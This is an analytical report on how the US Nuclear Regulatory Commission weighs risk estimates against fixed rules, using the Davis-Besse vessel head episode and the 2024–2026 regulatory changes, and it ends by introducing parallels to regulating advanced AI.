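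The claim about quality is harder to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists studied plant risk assessments and called the results "overly optimistic", partly because they covered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel stored in pools. Core damage frequency still leaves out the pools. The group also complained that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations, but that complaint has less force now that engineering societies have written standards and peer reviewers check PRAs against them.

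### Why relief is easier to get than protection

An owner decides whether to ask for relief and from which requirement, so the NRC mostly sees cases where the PRA favors loosening a requirement. If a PRA exposes a weakness that breaks no rule, the owner can leave it alone. The NRC can order a fix, but the order has to pass the backfit test unless adequate protection or compliance is at stake.

Suppose a PRA shows that dropping one requirement would raise a plant's CDF by 5 × 10⁻⁶, and that installing another pump would lower it by the same amount. The increase counts as small, so staff could approve dropping the requirement, however little money that saves, if the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and the change satisfies the other principles. But the NRC could normally require the pump only if its benefit justified its cost. On Rubin's figures for the blackout rule, a reduction of that size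 averts about 280 person-rem over 25 years, worth $280,000. Even if the NRC valued each person-rem five times as highly, it could not normally require a pump that cost more than $1.4 million.

This asymmetry comes from the rules around PRA, and a regulator could use the same estimates to add protection. Apostolakis's 2012 proposal would have had every owner use a PRA to look for weaknesses, but the commissioners did not adopt it. According to Power Magazine, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) urged the NRC to examine whether to require PRAs for natural hazards.

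Voluntary relief has also brought some improvements. Owners who wanted flexibility on fire protection or generator repairs paid for smoke detectors and spare generators that no rule required. The net effect on safety therefore depends on how good the risk estimates are, and these were severely tested at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

The top of a pressurized-water reactor's vessel is a removable steel cap called the head. At Davis-Besse it was 6 inches thick, and 69 nozzles passed through it to carry the control rod drives. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin stainless steel lining protects the inside.

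In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles in a reactor vessel head. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out and leave a hole in the head. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most susceptible reactors to shut down and inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting.

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the plant's refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The other six reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's license allowed no leakage through the coolant boundary. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down.

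The NRC never issued the order. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), by NRC Inspector General Hubert Bell, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president on about November 27 that the draft order had gone to the commissioners. The manager asked whether the company could offer anything that would persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor by February 16 and to take several precautions until then.

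Staff met on November 28 and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to proceed with the order rather than accept the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked a narrower question, whether an ejected nozzle or another serious event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed it was not, and the NRC accepted the offer.

### The estimate behind the delay

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) sets out the risk calculation. NRC staff estimated that a nozzle would fail about 0.02 times a year. They took from FirstEnergy a probability of 0.0027 that the resulting loss of coolant would damage the core:

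0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The NRC estimated that the seven weeks added about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. A simple proportional calculation gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

Whether that was acceptable depends on the measure used. As an annual rate, the increase was five times the level above which staff would not normally consider a change. Averaged over a year, as in the earlier generator example, it counts as small. But the estimate was ten times the NRC's guideline at the time for temporary relaxations, which was 5 × 10⁻⁷. NRC officials told GAO that they had accepted the risk because it was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed that they had used the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁶. However, the NRC had given that figure in its written assessment in December 2002, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support the officials'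 account.

The single figure also left out a wide range of uncertainty. A critical paper, *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), reproduces a staff briefing slide that put the increase between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The low end is barely above "very small", and the high end is 13 times the level above which staff would normally refuse to consider an increase. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown the estimate was of questionable value.

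Staff had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, so they borrowed the five principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174. According to a staff slide, Davis-Besse probably did not meet current regulations, one of its three barriers was probably degraded, its safety margins were probably reduced, and nobody could monitor the nozzles until the inspection. The only principle the plant might satisfy was that any increase in risk be small, although under the guide a change is expected to satisfy all five. In September, staff had concluded that the plant met the regulations but failed the other four principles, including the one on risk. They did not document what had changed.

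FirstEnergy's precautions did not explain the reversal. The company claimed that three of them would each cut the risk from a cracked nozzle by 16 or 17 percent. Even if all three claims were right, together they would cut the risk by about 42 percent, which would lower an increase of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ only to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. One precaution was to run the reactor 7 °F cooler. NRC staff calculated that this would reduce a crack's growth over two months by less than 2 degrees of the nozzle's 360-degree circumference. Another was to dedicate an operator to switching the emergency pumps to a new water source during an accident, but NRC inspectors later learned that this operator would have other duties too.

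The guide was also a poor fit because it was meant for license changes, where the owner has to show that the change is safe and missing information counts against the request. At Davis-Besse, the NRC was deciding whether to act against a running plant. The Inspector General concluded that the agency had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. Proving there was a leak required the inspection, which could only be done with the plant shut down.

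### The hole in the vessel head

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002. Workers found cracked and leaking nozzles, with fewer and smaller cracks than NRC staff had conservatively assumed. In March they also found a cavity beside one nozzle, about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, that went through all 6 inches of the ordinary steel. Only the stainless steel lining, at most three-eighths of an inch thick, held back cooling water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

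The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. Staff had assumed that leaking coolant would flash to steam and leave dry boric acid, which is harmless, but some of the acid stayed wet and corroded the steel. An internal NRC memo had described this danger in 1994 and concluded that corrosion would need at least six to nine years to threaten the head. By late 2001 that time had nearly run out. Such corrosion had already occurred at French plants, and France required thorough nozzle examinations at every refueling. Japan replaced the most susceptible heads before anyone found cracks in them.

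In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Chairman Richard Meserve (2003) replied to the Inspector General for the commissioners. He wrote that the staff had judged the cracking correctly and could not have considered corrosion they did not know about, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to fault them for this. He accepted part of one of the five findings, agreeing that the staff had not documented their reasons in time and had misunderstood some of the precautions.

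A later NRC study gives Meserve some support. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the frequency of an ejected nozzle at about 0.01 a year, half the 2001 estimate. For the accident the staff had in mind, their figure was reasonable and even cautious. The trouble was the accident they had left out:

| Size of the loss of coolant | Usual estimate, per year | With the damaged head | Increase |
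| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 340 times |
| Medium | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 | 375 times |
| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 6,000 times |

Together these amount to about a one in five chance that the plant would have lost coolant during the year before the discovery. The numbers are rough because the analysts relied partly on expert judgment about how fast the cavity had grown.

Two more defects came to light while the plant was shut down. After a large loss of coolant, the emergency pumps first draw on a tank and then recirculate water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment. Debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps would probably have failed if fibers reached them. Both problems dated back to the plant's original construction or design. For the most important accident sequence, the analysts assumed a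 0.2 chance of a blocked sump and a 0.8 chance that the crew could not work around it:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻³

Including the other accident sequences, the three defects added an estimated 6 × 10⁻³ to the plant's probability of core damage over one year, or about one chance in 170. That is slightly more than the 5.2 × 10⁻³ core-damage accidents a year that would be expected from all 104 reactors then licensed if each had the median American core damage frequency.

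The 2005 figure covers a full year and two defects that nobody had known about, so it is not a corrected version of the 2001 figure. But the damaged head alone added more than 10⁻⁴, and the episode strongly supports the critics' claim that PRA can mislead about a plant in poor condition.

Davis-Besse is weaker evidence for going back to deterministic rules alone, because those failed too. The license allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the leak that hollowed out the reactor vessel head was probably about a fortieth of that. The inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation that hid the nozzles. On paper, the sump and pumps met the requirement to cool the core after a design-basis accident, but they might not have worked.

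### What the investigators found

The Inspector General attributed the delay "in large part" to a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve said this was wrong because the experts had unanimously seen no significant safety concern. In fact, they had been unanimous only on the narrower question. GAO found no record that supported or refuted the Inspector General's explanation. Staff kept no record of the key meeting, so the evidence probably can't settle the dispute.

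Staff acknowledged that they had chosen the original deadline, December 31, partly so that owners could plan their inspections without undue cost. The date had no technical basis, so staff had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why operation was safe on December 31 and unsafe a few days later.

Bell's second inquiry covered the refueling shutdown of April 2000, when an NRC inspector at the plant received a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, quotes the NRC's acknowledgment of an "institutional failure".

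GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC rejected two. The NRC said it already had enough guidance on shutting plants down, and that judging an owner's safety culture (the priority its people give to safety) was too subjective and came too close to managing the plant. NRC (2004) also complained that GAO's draft lacked a balanced perspective. GAO's case for shutdown guidance seems stronger, because staff had used a guide meant for another purpose and then departed from it. The NRC did require more thorough inspections of vessel heads, a new deterministic requirement that came after the damage, as the fire rules had come after Browns Ferry.

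### Grading violations by risk

The NRC also uses risk estimates to oversee plant owners. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, staff estimate how much a violation or other failing raised the plant's CDF and assign the failing a color. Worse colors lead to more inspection. Owners also report indicators such as how often their reactors shut down unexpectedly.

| Grade | Increase in CDF per year | Finding at Davis-Besse |
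| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | High-pressure pumps |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Containment sump |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Vessel head |

This system rates a broken generator and a blocked sump on the same scale and directs inspectors to the most important failures. The white finding against Palo Verde in 2007 also shows that the NRC has used PRA for more than granting relief.

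The process can grade only problems that someone has found. Between April 2000 and March 2002, no NRC assessment of Davis-Besse mentioned leakage. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so the plant got fewer inspections and questions. When the NRC adopted the new process, it also dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programs, because inspectors had seldom had time to use it. One official told GAO that the vessel head had not been "on the radar screen". When regulators direct attention by estimated risk, underestimating a risk also makes the error less likely to be discovered.

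Grading findings one at a time can hide how they combine. With a sound vessel head, the sump defect added at most a few times 10⁻⁵ to the risk, and the pump defect added a few times 10⁻⁶. Both mattered far more once the damaged head made a loss of coolant likely. The grades also involve judgment. The best estimates for the sump fell in the white range, but the NRC decided that the uncertainty justified yellow.

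In 2006, GAO reviewed the process using five years of inspection results and concluded that oversight of plant safety had improved but still needed refinement. That year the NRC began to consider safety culture in its assessments, despite its earlier objections.

### The 2006 audit

The grades depend partly on the NRC's own risk models of each plant. Scientech, a contractor, examined these models for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006). Scientech found that the NRC followed good practice in the areas it examined and generally used PRA appropriately in regulating plants, though some uses needed more technical review.

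Its two formal findings concerned record-keeping. Some regional analysts were using newer versions of the models that no one had fully documented, so two analysts could reach different results without knowing why. The NRC had also not clearly defined quality requirements for the software that ran the models. The agency agreed with the findings, and *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum 2008) reports that it had resolved one of the three recommendations by July 2008, while another still awaited action.

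These findings support critics only in part. They show that the NRC held owners' PRAs to a higher standard than its own, but not that the models were badly wrong. The evaluation also did not assess whether the NRC's efforts to expand PRA use had been effective.

### Have plants become less safe?

The usual measures of plant performance have improved, which suggests that looser requirements have not done serious harm. By the late 1990s automatic shutdowns had fallen to about an eighth of their early-1980s rate, and the average estimated CDF has roughly halved since the mid-1990s.

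Risk-informed regulation is much harder to credit with these gains. Most of the fall in shutdowns came before the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998. According to GAO, the NRC said it could adopt the risk-informed approach because safety had already improved with more than 25 years of operating experience. On that account, better performance was as much a cause of the new regulation as a result of it.

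In the same years, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and plant owners could no longer pass most costs on to customers. Unplanned shutdowns then cost owners money, which gave them a reason to maintain equipment well whatever the NRC required, but also a reason to put off inspections, as FirstEnergy did. Maintenance practices and operators' experience changed too, so the national averages cannot isolate the effect of any one cause.

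Part of the fall in estimated CDF also reflects changes in the models. Accident precursors are more informative because the NRC starts with a failure or degraded condition that actually occurred and calculates how close it came to damaging the core. Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a precursor as an event that adds at least 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, and the NRC calls one "significant" at 10⁻³. A 2004 NRC paper describes the program as a way to track trends and a partial check on PRAs. At the time, the agency's target was no more than one significant precursor a year, and it was about to lower that to zero. The NRC identified no other significant precursor in the two decades after Davis-Besse.

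That is reassuring, but precursors share some weaknesses with the PRAs they are meant to check. The NRC calculates the size of precursors with the same plant models, so an event can look harmless if the model omits the accident it could have led to. The NRC also counts precursors only after they are discovered. In the late 1990s Davis-Besse had a leaking nozzle, a sump that could clog and pumps that could not handle debris, and none of these appeared in the figures for those years. A simple count also treats an event of 10⁻⁶ the same as one of 6 × 10⁻³, which is 6,000 times as large.

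The absence of accidents also does not settle whether looser requirements raised the core-damage frequency (CDF). About 100 American reactors have run for the 28 years since 1998, or about 2,800 reactor-years, without a core-damage accident. If the true CDF was 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year throughout, the chance of that record was 87 percent. If looser requirements had doubled the CDF, the chance would still have been 76 percent.

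A better test would compare how often particular equipment fails before and after an owner relaxes its treatment, using plants that made the change later as a comparison group. Valves and pumps fail often enough across the fleet for a large increase to show up within a few years. But owners no longer have to report failures of low-ranked safety equipment under section 50.69 to the NRC, so the companies that benefit from the relaxed requirements now hold most of the data for that test.

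## How do the ADVANCE Act, the 2025 executive order and the 2026 rules shift the balance?

Until 2024 the NRC largely decided for itself how fast to move from fixed requirements toward risk estimates, and it moved slowly. The pipe-break rule, for example, had been pending since 2003. Congress and the White House have since told the agency to move faster, and in 2026 it proposed rewriting much of its reactor licensing regulation.

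### Pressure from Congress and the White House

The ADVANCE Act, which became law on July 9, 2024, called for more efficient nuclear licensing and regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society, which the NRC did in January 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026) lists "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" among the agency's tasks. When Congress created the NRC, it separated safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission's promotion of nuclear power. The new wording slightly weakens that separation, but it did not relax any particular requirement.

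Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, went much further. It directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 18 months. Two of its instructions, which the NRC quotes in its July 2026 proposal, concern the balance between fixed rules and risk estimates. Section 5(h) calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". Section 5(f) calls for "stringent thresholds" for when the NRC may demand design changes after construction has begun.

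The NRC planned 27 rulemakings in response. In March 2026, its officials said they were on target to meet the November 23 deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The NRC had not finished the two most important proposals when the deadline passed. The planned dates below are as of September 1 and come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

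| Rule | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part 53 | Optional licensing framework built around a risk assessment | In force since April 29 |
| Sunset rule for aircraft impacts | Ends the duty to assess a new design against a large airliner | Final; the duty lapses on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it |
| Reactor designs authorized by the Energy or War Department | Lets applicants reuse those departments' authorizations | Final version issued in October |
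| Reactor licensing package | Thresholds for accidents, alternatives to fixed criteria, and 15 other measures | Proposed in July; final rule planned for February 26, 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Removes the "as low as is reasonably achievable" standard | Proposed in July; final rule planned for February 17, 2027 |
| Part 57 | Separate licensing for microreactors and reactors of similar risk | Proposed in May; final rule planned for January 26, 2027 |
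| Second reactor package | Changes to earthquake design, reporting, and new requirements for existing plants | Proposed in September; final rule planned for March 31, 2027 |

Congress also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the president signed on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law contains four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*.

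### Part 53

In 2019, Congress required a new framework for advanced reactors, and the NRC finished that framework, Part 53, nearly two years before the legal deadline. Under the older frameworks, Parts 50 and 52, a license rests largely on deterministic analysis and the General Design Criteria. A Part 53 applicant must perform a comprehensive risk assessment to find the failures and hazards that could endanger the public.

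Under the rule, each applicant proposes its own measures of total plant risk, and a target for each, for the NRC to approve. The rule sets no limit on core damage frequency (CDF), which would make little sense for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. A draft guide describes three ways to propose the measures and targets. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports the guide, which resembles the recommendations in White's 2024 report for the group.

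The NRC's October 2024 proposal for Part 53 kept several deterministic elements. An applicant still had to analyze design-basis accidents, relying only on safety-related equipment, and show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. It also had to provide defense in depth to compensate for uncertainty, and could not rely exclusively on one feature, however robust. In the terms of the 1999 debate, this last condition is structuralist because it applies whatever the risk assessment shows.

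Applicants can still choose Part 50 or 52. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in July that the agency was aiming for "optionality" and did not want to force new technologies into frameworks that no longer suit them, according to Power Magazine. Having a choice makes sense for designs as different as a large water-cooled plant and a factory-built microreactor. It also lets each applicant pick the framework most favorable to its design, much as owners of running plants pick which requirements to challenge.

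### Numbers for judgment, and judgment for numbers

The 553-page July package supplies some of the fixed numbers that Executive Order 14300 calls for in place of the regulator's judgment. But it also lets applicants replace many existing fixed numbers with criteria that someone has to judge case by case. The radiation proposal, issued the same day, moves toward fixed numbers, in line with the order.

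| Question | Current answer | Proposed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which accidents must safety equipment handle? | A list chosen largely by engineering judgment | Those that start at least once in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Which accidents need no analysis? | No general cutoff | Those that start less than once in a million reactor-years |
| How hot may the fuel get, or how high may the pressure go? | Fixed limits | Fixed limits, or alternatives that the applicant justifies |
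| Which plant changes need no prior approval? | Those without a "more than minimal" increase in risk | The same, with a numerical way to show it |
| How far below the dose limits must radiation exposure be? | As low as is reasonably achievable | Set measures that depend on the expected dose |

### Which accidents count

The regulation itself would only define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event". The numbers are in a draft guide, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards summarized in its July letter. The frequencies apply to the initiating event, and the applicant must use the upper 95 percent confidence bound of its estimate instead of the mean:

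- At 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year or more, the event is in the design basis. The applicant analyzes it with the traditional conservative methods and relies on safety-related equipment.
- Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the applicant may use realistic assumptions and count ordinary equipment that the event leaves intact. It must still evaluate the main uncertainties, check for "cliff-edge" effects, and show that defense in depth and safety margins are adequate.
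- Below 10⁻⁶, no analysis is necessary unless another regulation requires it, as the rules on station blackout and failed shutdowns do for those accidents.

Using the upper bound is a safeguard because the less engineers know about an event's frequency, the more strictly the event is treated. An event with a mean frequency of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year just reaches the design basis if the estimate is as uncertain as a typical CDF, with a 90 percent range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. If engineers know the frequency to within a factor of three either way, the upper bound is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the event stays out. The ACRS had wanted uncertainty to count in this way in 1999, but Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174 left out that approach.

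The middle category also resembles the "extended design-basis" group that the Fukushima task force proposed in 2011 and the commissioners rejected. The middle category would give applicants a standard way to treat events that now have separate rules or no rules.

The thresholds are determinate, but it is harder to see how they could be data-backed. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, engineers need about 30,000 reactor-years without that event. To show that it happens less than once in a million reactor-years, they need about 3 million. The world's reactors have run for little more than 20,000 reactor-years in total. Geological records can help with earthquakes and floods, but for most other rare events an applicant would have to depend on models and expert opinion, as the NRC did for pipe breaks. The judgment once used to choose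 the accidents would then be used to estimate their frequencies, where outsiders find it harder to see.

A cutoff for each event also doesn't limit their combined frequency. Suppose a design has 20 kinds of initiating event, each with an upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. None would need analysis, but together they could happen up to once in 100,000 years. If each led to a large early release, they could reach the benchmark of 10⁻⁵ a year for large early release frequency (LERF).

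The committee called the approach "viable" but raised two problems. First, the thresholds classify events only by frequency, so the committee suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, as British inspectors have. Second, the approach classifies initiating events, while the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry-developed method that many designers of advanced reactors already use, classifies whole accident sequences and uses different cutoffs. Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, and both emergency generators then fail in one case out of 1,700. The full sequence has a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Under the guide, the loss of grid power is a design basis event. Under the industry method, the full sequence falls into the rarer category. The terms "design basis event" and "design basis accident" also have different meanings in the two methods,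 and the proposal would leave "design basis accident" undefined in Part 50. The pipe-break provisions in the same package use a third cutoff, 10⁻⁵.

### Alternatives to fixed limits

New sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let an applicant or owner propose its own acceptance criterion in place of a fixed limit, such as one on temperature, pressure or dose. An applicant could also depart from the General Design Criteria if it justified doing so in its application. For Criterion 28, it could use an accident that suits its own design instead of the ejection of a control rod from the core, one of the original design-basis accidents.

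Such a departure currently needs an exemption, and the applicant generally has to show special circumstances as well as safety. Nieh called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, told the American Nuclear Society's news magazine that the goal was to stop regulating by exemption. The complaint is fair for reactors cooled by gas or molten salt, since many of the fixed limits guard against hazards those reactors do not have.

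The alternatives must keep adequate defense in depth and sufficient safety margins. Under the guidance, a panel of specialists would judge whether they do, as under section 50.69, and applicants would have to consider the cumulative effect of several alternatives. The committee supported this approach. But the NRC has never settled how much defense in depth is adequate. Murley's answer in 2000, that the existing rules already set the amount, no longer works once an applicant replaces those rules one by one.

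Siting rules would shift in the same way. The NRC would still prefer areas of low population density but allow denser ones when an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justifies it. The NRC has not yet written guidance for that assessment, and the 1986 safety goals can't serve as guidance because they don't limit total deaths.

The committee also warned that the breadth and speed of the work could have left contradictions in the text, and told staff to use the comment period to find them. It had already found one in Appendix T, a new quality assurance option for repeat builds of a design. The appendix's software requirement covers only functions needed in design basis conditions, so it would miss digital equipment that a plant relies on for defense in depth.

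### Changes that owners approve themselves

Section 50.59 lets an owner change its plant without NRC approval if the change does not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Under the proposal, the owner could show this with a PRA. The increase would have to be less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for CDF and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for LERF, half the levels that Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls "very small". The plant's total CDF and LERF would also have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ a year. The NRC says this would supplement the deterministic licensing basis, not replace it.

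Small increases could add up. A plant with the median CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could make 100 changes, each adding just under 5 × 10⁻⁷, before its total reached 10⁻⁴.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found detailed guidance on the PRA and the numbers, but little on how an owner should carry out the deterministic half of the test, which is to decide whether defense in depth and safety margins are still acceptable. The draft guide mostly tells owners to document and justify their conclusion.

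Suppose an owner wants to replace an automatic valve with one that an operator opens by hand, and the PRA shows an increase in core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is small enough to pass on risk. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, heavy reliance on procedures counts against a change. NRC staff now weigh that when they review a request made under the guide, but the new provision would leave it to the owner who wants the change. NRC staff reached opposite conclusions about the generators at Cook and Palo Verde using the same guidance, so dozens of owners would probably not reach consistent ones.

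The committee wanted to keep the provision, but recommended that early NRC audits of self-approved changes focus on defense in depth and margins, and that staff revise the guidance based on the findings. That is a reasonable safeguard if the audits happen. The NRC says it has also "rebalanced" its inspection program to match the industry's safety performance. Davis-Besse received fewer inspections for roughly the same reason while its vessel head was corroding.

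Owners could also change their analysis methods without NRC approval if the agency had approved their program for checking computer models. The committee thought this suited companies with long operating records better than designers of new reactors, who have little data to check a model against.

Meanwhile, the NRC would find it harder to require changes itself. The package would remove "increased standardization" as a reason for ordering changes to a certified design. This proposal is based partly on experience at Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, where the builders had to request approval for changes that, according to the NRC, "may not have been important to safety". The second package would revise the backfit rule, which governs how the agency sets new requirements for existing plants, and would cut routine reporting, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*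 (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance generally supports that package but had concerns about dropping some of the reports.

### What the changes would save

The NRC estimates that the July package would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or $1.26 billion with future savings discounted at 3 percent a year and $802 million at 7 percent. Nieh presented it as a way to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", but acknowledged that the savings depend on how well the NRC carries out the new programs. He also worried that owners would give up on options that were available but hard to use, a concern supported by the slow start of section 50.69.

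### Radiation below the limits

For about 50 years, American facilities that use radioactive material have had to keep radiation doses to workers and the public within set limits and, below those limits, "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model.

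The proposal would remove ALARA and leave the dose limits unchanged. A "graded approach" would require more protective measures as workers' expected doses neared the limits (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Associated Press, 2026). Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Officials argued that ALARA had led to open-ended, subjective demands at very low doses.

Suppose 1,000 workers at a plant receive an average of 0.1 rem a year, against a limit of 5 rem, and a new shield would halve that. The shield would avert 50 person-rem a year, worth $50,000 at the $1,000 per person-rem that the NRC used for the blackout rule. Under ALARA, an owner who could install it for less than that a year would have trouble justifying a refusal. Under rules that require more protection only as doses near the limit, the owner would probably have no legal duty to install it, since the average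 dose is already a fiftieth of the limit. The NRC expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses low, and owners have other reasons to do so.

The model also matters outside the plant, because the benefit side of a backfit analysis is largely a count of averted person-rem, and much of the collective dose from an accident comes from small doses to many people. At $1,000 per person-rem, the blackout rule needed only 61,500 of its estimated 145,000 averted person-rem to justify its cost. If the NRC stopped counting low doses, and they made up more than about 58 percent of the total, the rule would fail that test.

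### The aircraft rule

Executive Order 14270, of April 2025, directed the NRC and other agencies to attach expiry dates to regulations. The NRC concluded that the order did not apply to most of its rules, because they were part of its licensing system or necessary to protect the public. It still chose a few rules it considered outdated to receive expiry dates, including a 2009 requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft crash and reduce the need for operators to act afterward.

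The NRC put an expiry date on this requirement in December 2025, then withdrew the date in January 2026 after critical comments from three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic organization. It restored the date on April 8. The requirement now ends on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC asks the public about costs and benefits and then extends it by up to five years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) gives several reasons for ending the aircraft requirement. The requirement was never necessary for adequate protection. Better cockpit doors and airport security have made an attack less likely. Section 50.155 already requires plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. Part 53, which omits the requirement, makes applicants assess their risks comprehensively.

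The last reason is weak for applicants who use Part 50 or 52, since the NRC describes those licenses as largely deterministic. Commenters also pointed out that section 50.155 covers the response after an attack, while the aircraft requirement covers how the plant is built. The NRC agreed that the objectives were "slightly different" but held that the aircraft requirement was not needed for adequate protection.

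The expiry date and the self-approval proposal could together weaken protection against aircraft crashes. Plants that already have an aircraft analysis would keep it in their licensing basis, but the NRC agrees that some owners could then change the related features under section 50.59. Because PRAs generally leave out sabotage, an owner who wanted to remove a feature that protects only against a deliberate crash would calculate no increase in CDF. The main obstacle to removing it would be the owner's own judgment about defense in depth.

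### Who makes the judgments

Pressure on the regulator can affect a finding that defense in depth is "adequate", because the finding depends on the people who make it, but it doesn't change a limit of 2,200 °F. The NRC's independence therefore matters more as the rules rely more on such findings.

In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. A February 2025 order had already required the NRC to submit its rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews those it considers significant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) found that the second reactor package had spent 46 days at the office by the start of September, and that public comment periods averaged 30 days.

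Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned in May 2025 that compromising the agency's independence would make a serious accident all but certain. E&E News' *House panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills* reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, threatened to block nuclear legislation over the firing and the White House reviews, but the subcommittee then passed six bills unanimously.

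Executive Order 14300 also reduced the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, the committee's licensing reviews now cover only "truly novel and noteworthy" issues. The committee's July letter examined five of the package's 17 measures, and it had advised on a sixth, the fuel provisions, in 2025. The six did not include emergency planning or 40-year license renewals. According to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, the most contested of the House bills would narrow the committee's role by statute to what the bill's sponsor called novel and safety-significant issues.

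Lyman's prediction goes further than the evidence supports. Formal independence did not stop the NRC in 2001 from letting Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks, and in 2013 an independent commission overrode its staff's recommendation on filtered vents. The committee can also still criticize the agency in public, as it did in its July letter. But both earlier decisions depended on judgment that fixed rules did not constrain, and the 2026 proposals would add many more such decisions while the committee that reviews them does less.

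## What does the nuclear record suggest for combining AI minimum rules with risk estimates?

Regulators of advanced AI are beginning to face the NRC's old problem of how much weight to give a risk estimate when it conflicts with a fixed rule. They worry most about general-purpose models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Such a model might help criminals break into computer networks or make biological weapons, or people might lose control of it. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data and do not design their internal workings part by part, so nobody has a blueprint to analyze.

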